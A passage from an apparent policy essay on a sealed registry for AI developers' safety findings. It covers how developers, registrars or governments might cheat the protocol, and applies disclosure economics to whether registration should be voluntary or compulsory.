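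|---|---|---|
| The developer seals contradictory claims | Serial numbers (step 3) and the readers (step 7) | It files some of them through a friendly company |
| The developer files late | Receipts (step 4), if there is a record of when it made the finding | Nobody writes the conclusion down |
| The developer never opens the file | The custodians (step 11) | The evidence in the file is invented |
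| A registrar backdates a receipt | The other registrar's receipt and the log (step 4) | It shifts the time by a few days within one week |
| A registrar leaks | Nothing, but it holds only roots, numbers and dates (steps 3 and 4) | Outsiders learn that a finding exists |
| A government blocks an opening | Custodians in other countries (step 5) and the public status (step 6) | It stops the developer from filing at all |

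**Contradictory claims.** In November 2007, a year before the vote, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a hash of their "prediction" in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. They had prepared twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, to show that nobody should use the hash function MD5 any more. Each of the eleven collisions took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary computer. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) had already described this trick, which they called the Nostradamus attack.

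All twelve documents matched a single commitment, so serial numbers would not have exposed the trick. SHA-3-512 prevents it today. If SHA-3-512 ever fails, the escrow copy will still show which document the developer deposited.

If the hash function is sound, a dishonest developer who wants to commit to twelve contradictory predictions has to seal twelve separate files and use twelve numbers. The readers would see the contradictions within 60 days, and the register would show eleven failures beside one success. The standard layout also prevents the developer from hiding the predictions in different parts of one Merkle tree and opening only the correct one, because the claim statement has to be in the first part and the proof that accompanies an opened part shows its position.

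Withdrawn files should stay on the developer's record. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar rule for checking claims that AI systems have made scientific discoveries. The testers decide in advance how much total risk of error they will accept, and every test they start uses up some of that allowance, even if they never finish it.

**Late filing.** A receipt does not show when the finding was made. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on an AI model that writes database queries, shows this problem on a small scale. The researchers hashed their plans before most of their experiments, in one case three minutes before the first result. But the dates come from their own records, and they first saved one plan together with its result. They intend to use an outside registry in future.

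Alder could make its dates more credible by having its testing software send the registrars a weekly hash of all its test logs. When the readers later examined the file, they could compare the logs with the filing date and see whether Alder had waited to file until a rival was about to publish. This would not help if Alder ran the test outside its usual system.

**Refusing to open.** The custodians can open the file without the developer, but they cannot explain unclear records or supply missing ones. The readers should therefore ask their questions at the first review, while the people who ran the test still work for the developer. A developer that fabricated consistent evidence might still fool them, particularly in a case like Alder's, where repeating the trial is expensive.

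**A dishonest registrar.** WoSign, a company that issued website certificates, was caught backdating them in 2016. Browsers had begun to block new certificates that used the weak hash function SHA-1, so WoSign issued some after 1 January and dated them December 2015. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, listed three that contained certificate-log timestamps from 2016. WoSign at first denied backdating but later admitted to it for 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016).

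The two registrars' receipts would expose a false date in the same way. Even if both registrars were dishonest, they could not add a receipt to a Monday hash that outsiders had already saved. Developers and journalists could also punish a dishonest registrar by refusing to accept its new receipts. Mozilla took a similar step in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, where it announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom. The dishonest registrar's old receipts would remain useful wherever the other registrar's receipt agreed.

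A leak is harder to punish because it may never be clear who was responsible. The registrars know too little to reveal a technique, but a reader who remembers the main idea could pass it on without copying anything. The protocol can only guard against this by limiting the number of readers.

**A government that blocks an opening.** One government can stop at most two custodians. The other three could still open the file, but only if all of them were reachable. If each custodian has a 90% chance of being reachable, blocking two lowers the chance of success from 99.1% to about 73%. Two governments acting together could stop four custodians and prevent the opening. The register would then show that the file was overdue and, where the law allowed, who had blocked the opening. A government could avoid this embarrassment by persuading the developer not to file, and probably only an employee would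 reveal that.

### Why silence is not enough of a warning

Each of these checks starts with a filing, so the most serious way to cheat is not to file. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published an argument that suggests this should rarely happen. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who can keep quiet about a product's faults but cannot lie about them. Sensible buyers assume that whatever he leaves out is bad, so his best response is to tell them everything.

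In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith illustrates the logic with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9. An employer therefore assumes that a silent student has a 2.9, and everyone above that does better by revealing their grade. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal their grades too. This continues until only the worst students have nothing to gain by revealing theirs.

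If AI developers were in the same position, those with reassuring results would publish them, and everyone would know that the silent ones had worrying results. But Milgrom points out that the argument assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that rivals could not exploit. In the version that Smith teaches, investors don't know whether a silent manager has any news, so managers with bad news can hide among those with none.

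Suppose there are 100 developers. A quarter have a model with a danger score of 20, half have one with a score of 50, and a quarter have one with a score of 80. A developer learns its model's score only by testing, and 60 of the 100 have tested. Developers cannot lie about their results, and each wants the public to think its model is as safe as possible.

- The 15 tested developers with a score of 20 and the 30 with a score of 50 publish.
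- The 15 tested developers with a score of 80 stay silent.
- The 40 that never tested are silent too. Their average score is 50.

The public can't tell the two silent groups apart, so it estimates a silent developer's score as:

(15 × 80 + 40 × 50) ÷ 55 ≈ 58

A developer with a score of 80 therefore looks 22 points safer by saying nothing. If 96 of the 100 had tested, only 4 silent developers would be untested and 24 would be hiding a bad result. The public's estimate for silent developers would rise to about 76, so saying nothing would make this developer look only 4 points safer. If all 100 had tested, saying nothing would not make it look any safer.

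Serial numbers help because they show outsiders that there is something to disclose. If Alder has used seven numbers and accounted for six, people can ask about the seventh. But when the registrars hold an entry back until January, outsiders can't tell for several months whether Alder has anything to disclose. This is a drawback of hiding a finding's existence, though probably one worth accepting when the finding is biological. Requiring developers to file for every new model, even if only to state that they haven't tested it, would remove much of the remaining doubt.

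People may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reports laboratory experiments in which players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and often withheld it when it was not. The players who had to guess the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly got feedback on their guesses. A register that publicly marks overdue files could provide some of that feedback, if people look at it.

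Silence is even harder to interpret when disclosure has a downside. In the example with the students, if revealing a grade were as bad for a student as losing 0.2 grade points, everyone below 2.4 would stay silent, including some who were not the worst. For an AI developer, disclosure may help an attacker, which also gives the developer a respectable excuse for silence. Showing the file to a few readers is much less risky than publishing it, so a developer that refuses even this has a weaker excuse.

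### Would a developer register voluntarily?

Developers would follow the protocol mainly because it would make their findings more credible. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, so a developer whose finding had passed a review would stand out. This would be especially useful if the developer wanted customers or officials to act on the result. If another company published the same idea in June, Birch could also prove that it had discovered its technique by 3 May.

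The legal effect is less certain, because a filing that shows a company took a danger seriously also shows that it knew about the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies with cyber insurance sometimes suppress investigators' findings because they could help prove negligence. The paper states that there is no reason to think AI companies will behave differently. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the same concern and suggested legal protection for those who report risks.

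Such protection should have conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes arrangements that can reduce penalties or grant immunity for organisations that find, promptly report and correct their own violations, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A similar rule in the protocol might give a developer a lower fine if it filed within 14 days and warned the right people, but the developer should still be held responsible for releasing the model anyway.

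Security is a better reason to hesitate. Registering creates an encrypted copy outside the company and brings in readers who may be careless. For a finding like Alder's, the risk of a leak could outweigh the value of a public record. The developer could reduce the risk by depositing only the claim statement and the participants' results, and letting readers see the task at the developer's premises. But then the custodians could not produce the full evidence if Alder later refused to cooperate.

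The other worry is rivals. Smith explains that a company has less reason to announce good news when the news would also encourage its competitors, and a new attack technique is news of this kind. Holding the entry back solves most of the problem for Alder. But Birch has to give its technique to competitors, some of which may try it on Birch's own models. Birch would have a strong incentive to repair those models before telling anyone. A delay of a few days for repairs is reasonable, but not a month.

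Companies would probably submit impressive findings to a voluntary register and leave out embarrassing ones, because a company gains prestige from discovering a weakness in everybody's safeguards but little from discovering that only its own fail. Similarly, according to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), food companies that labelled their products voluntarily tended to be those with healthier products, while compulsory labels also revealed bad qualities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 AI companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results when they released the model. It suggests that companies publish capability tests because these help sell models, whereas risk tests may invite lawsuits.

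More developers would take part if more of the process were private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about evaluators who work inside companies. But if the public does not know that a review took place, it cannot tell whether the developer dealt with the findings. The yearly list of serial numbers is about the least a register could publish and still be useful to outsiders.

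A voluntary register would work best if developers joined before they knew what they would find. For example, a company might publicly promise in January to register every serious finding that year. It could still register only the flattering ones, but doing so would break a public commitment.

A registrar's business depends mostly on its reputation, so it has good reason to avoid an obvious fraud like WoSign's. It has less reason to mark a large developer overdue if that developer might move its future filings elsewhere. A government would probably accept the protocol for Alder's finding, because it would get an early warning and gain nothing from publication. It might resist the protocol for Birch's finding if its intelligence services wanted to use the technique themselves.

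### Should registration be compulsory?

A law that required developers to register serious findings could, like the fear of lawsuits, discourage them from looking for any. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. In the model, companies have less reason to test when disclosure is compulsory, because they can't publish good results and hide bad ones.

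Among the 100 developers, one that hasn't tested looks like a 58 under voluntary disclosure. If it tests, it has a 25% chance of getting a 20 and a 50% chance of getting a 50, both of which it can publish. It also has a 25% chance of getting an 80, which it will hide so that it still looks like a 58. On average it will look like a 45, so testing improves its reputation by about 13 points. Under compulsory disclosure, everyone knows that a silent developer has not tested, so it looks like a 50. If it tests, its average published score is also 50, so testing no longer improves its reputation on average.

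In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies still do some testing when disclosure is compulsory, because the results help them set better prices. AI developers have other reasons to test, such as not wanting to cause a disaster. But the model shows why a law that only requires developers to report what they know could reduce testing and leave everyone knowing less. In the model, either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much testing the company would give up if disclosure were compulsory.

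Heavier liability might not solve the problem. If courts hold companies responsible only for carelessness, Polinsky and Shavell reach much the same conclusions. If companies have to pay for all the harm they cause, the two rules become equivalent in the model because customers know they will receive compensation. But no AI company could compensate everyone after a major biological attack, and most of the victims would not be its customers.

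Compulsory tests are again the best remedy, though imperfect. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be preferable if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but they doubt that it knows enough to do so. They cite US rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. AI rules would have similar gaps, so a developer could pass every required biology test without running the one that would reveal a danger.

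Developers would give up less testing under the protocol than in the model, for two reasons. Registration doesn't require publication, so a developer with a bad result faces private review before public scrutiny. Regulators could also reward testing, for instance by giving legal protection only to developers that had carried out a reasonable range of tests.

A law could make registration compulsory for only some findings. Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, found that the most efficient policy in their model of company disclosure forces companies to reveal news that is bad enough and lets them volunteer good news. The equivalent here would be to make the largest developers register a finding when the result of a required test crosses a danger threshold, or when they find an attack that works on systems many other people use. Alder and Birch would both have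 to file. Registering results below the threshold could remain voluntary, since developers already have good reason to publicise reassuring ones.

Enforcement would still be difficult for discoveries made outside the required tests. A regulator knows when a biology test is due, so it can notice that a developer has not filed the result. It has no comparable way to notice that Birch kept quiet about its technique. To detect withheld findings of this kind, the regulator would have to rely largely on inspections and protected complaints from employees, and some developers would probably get away with saying nothing.
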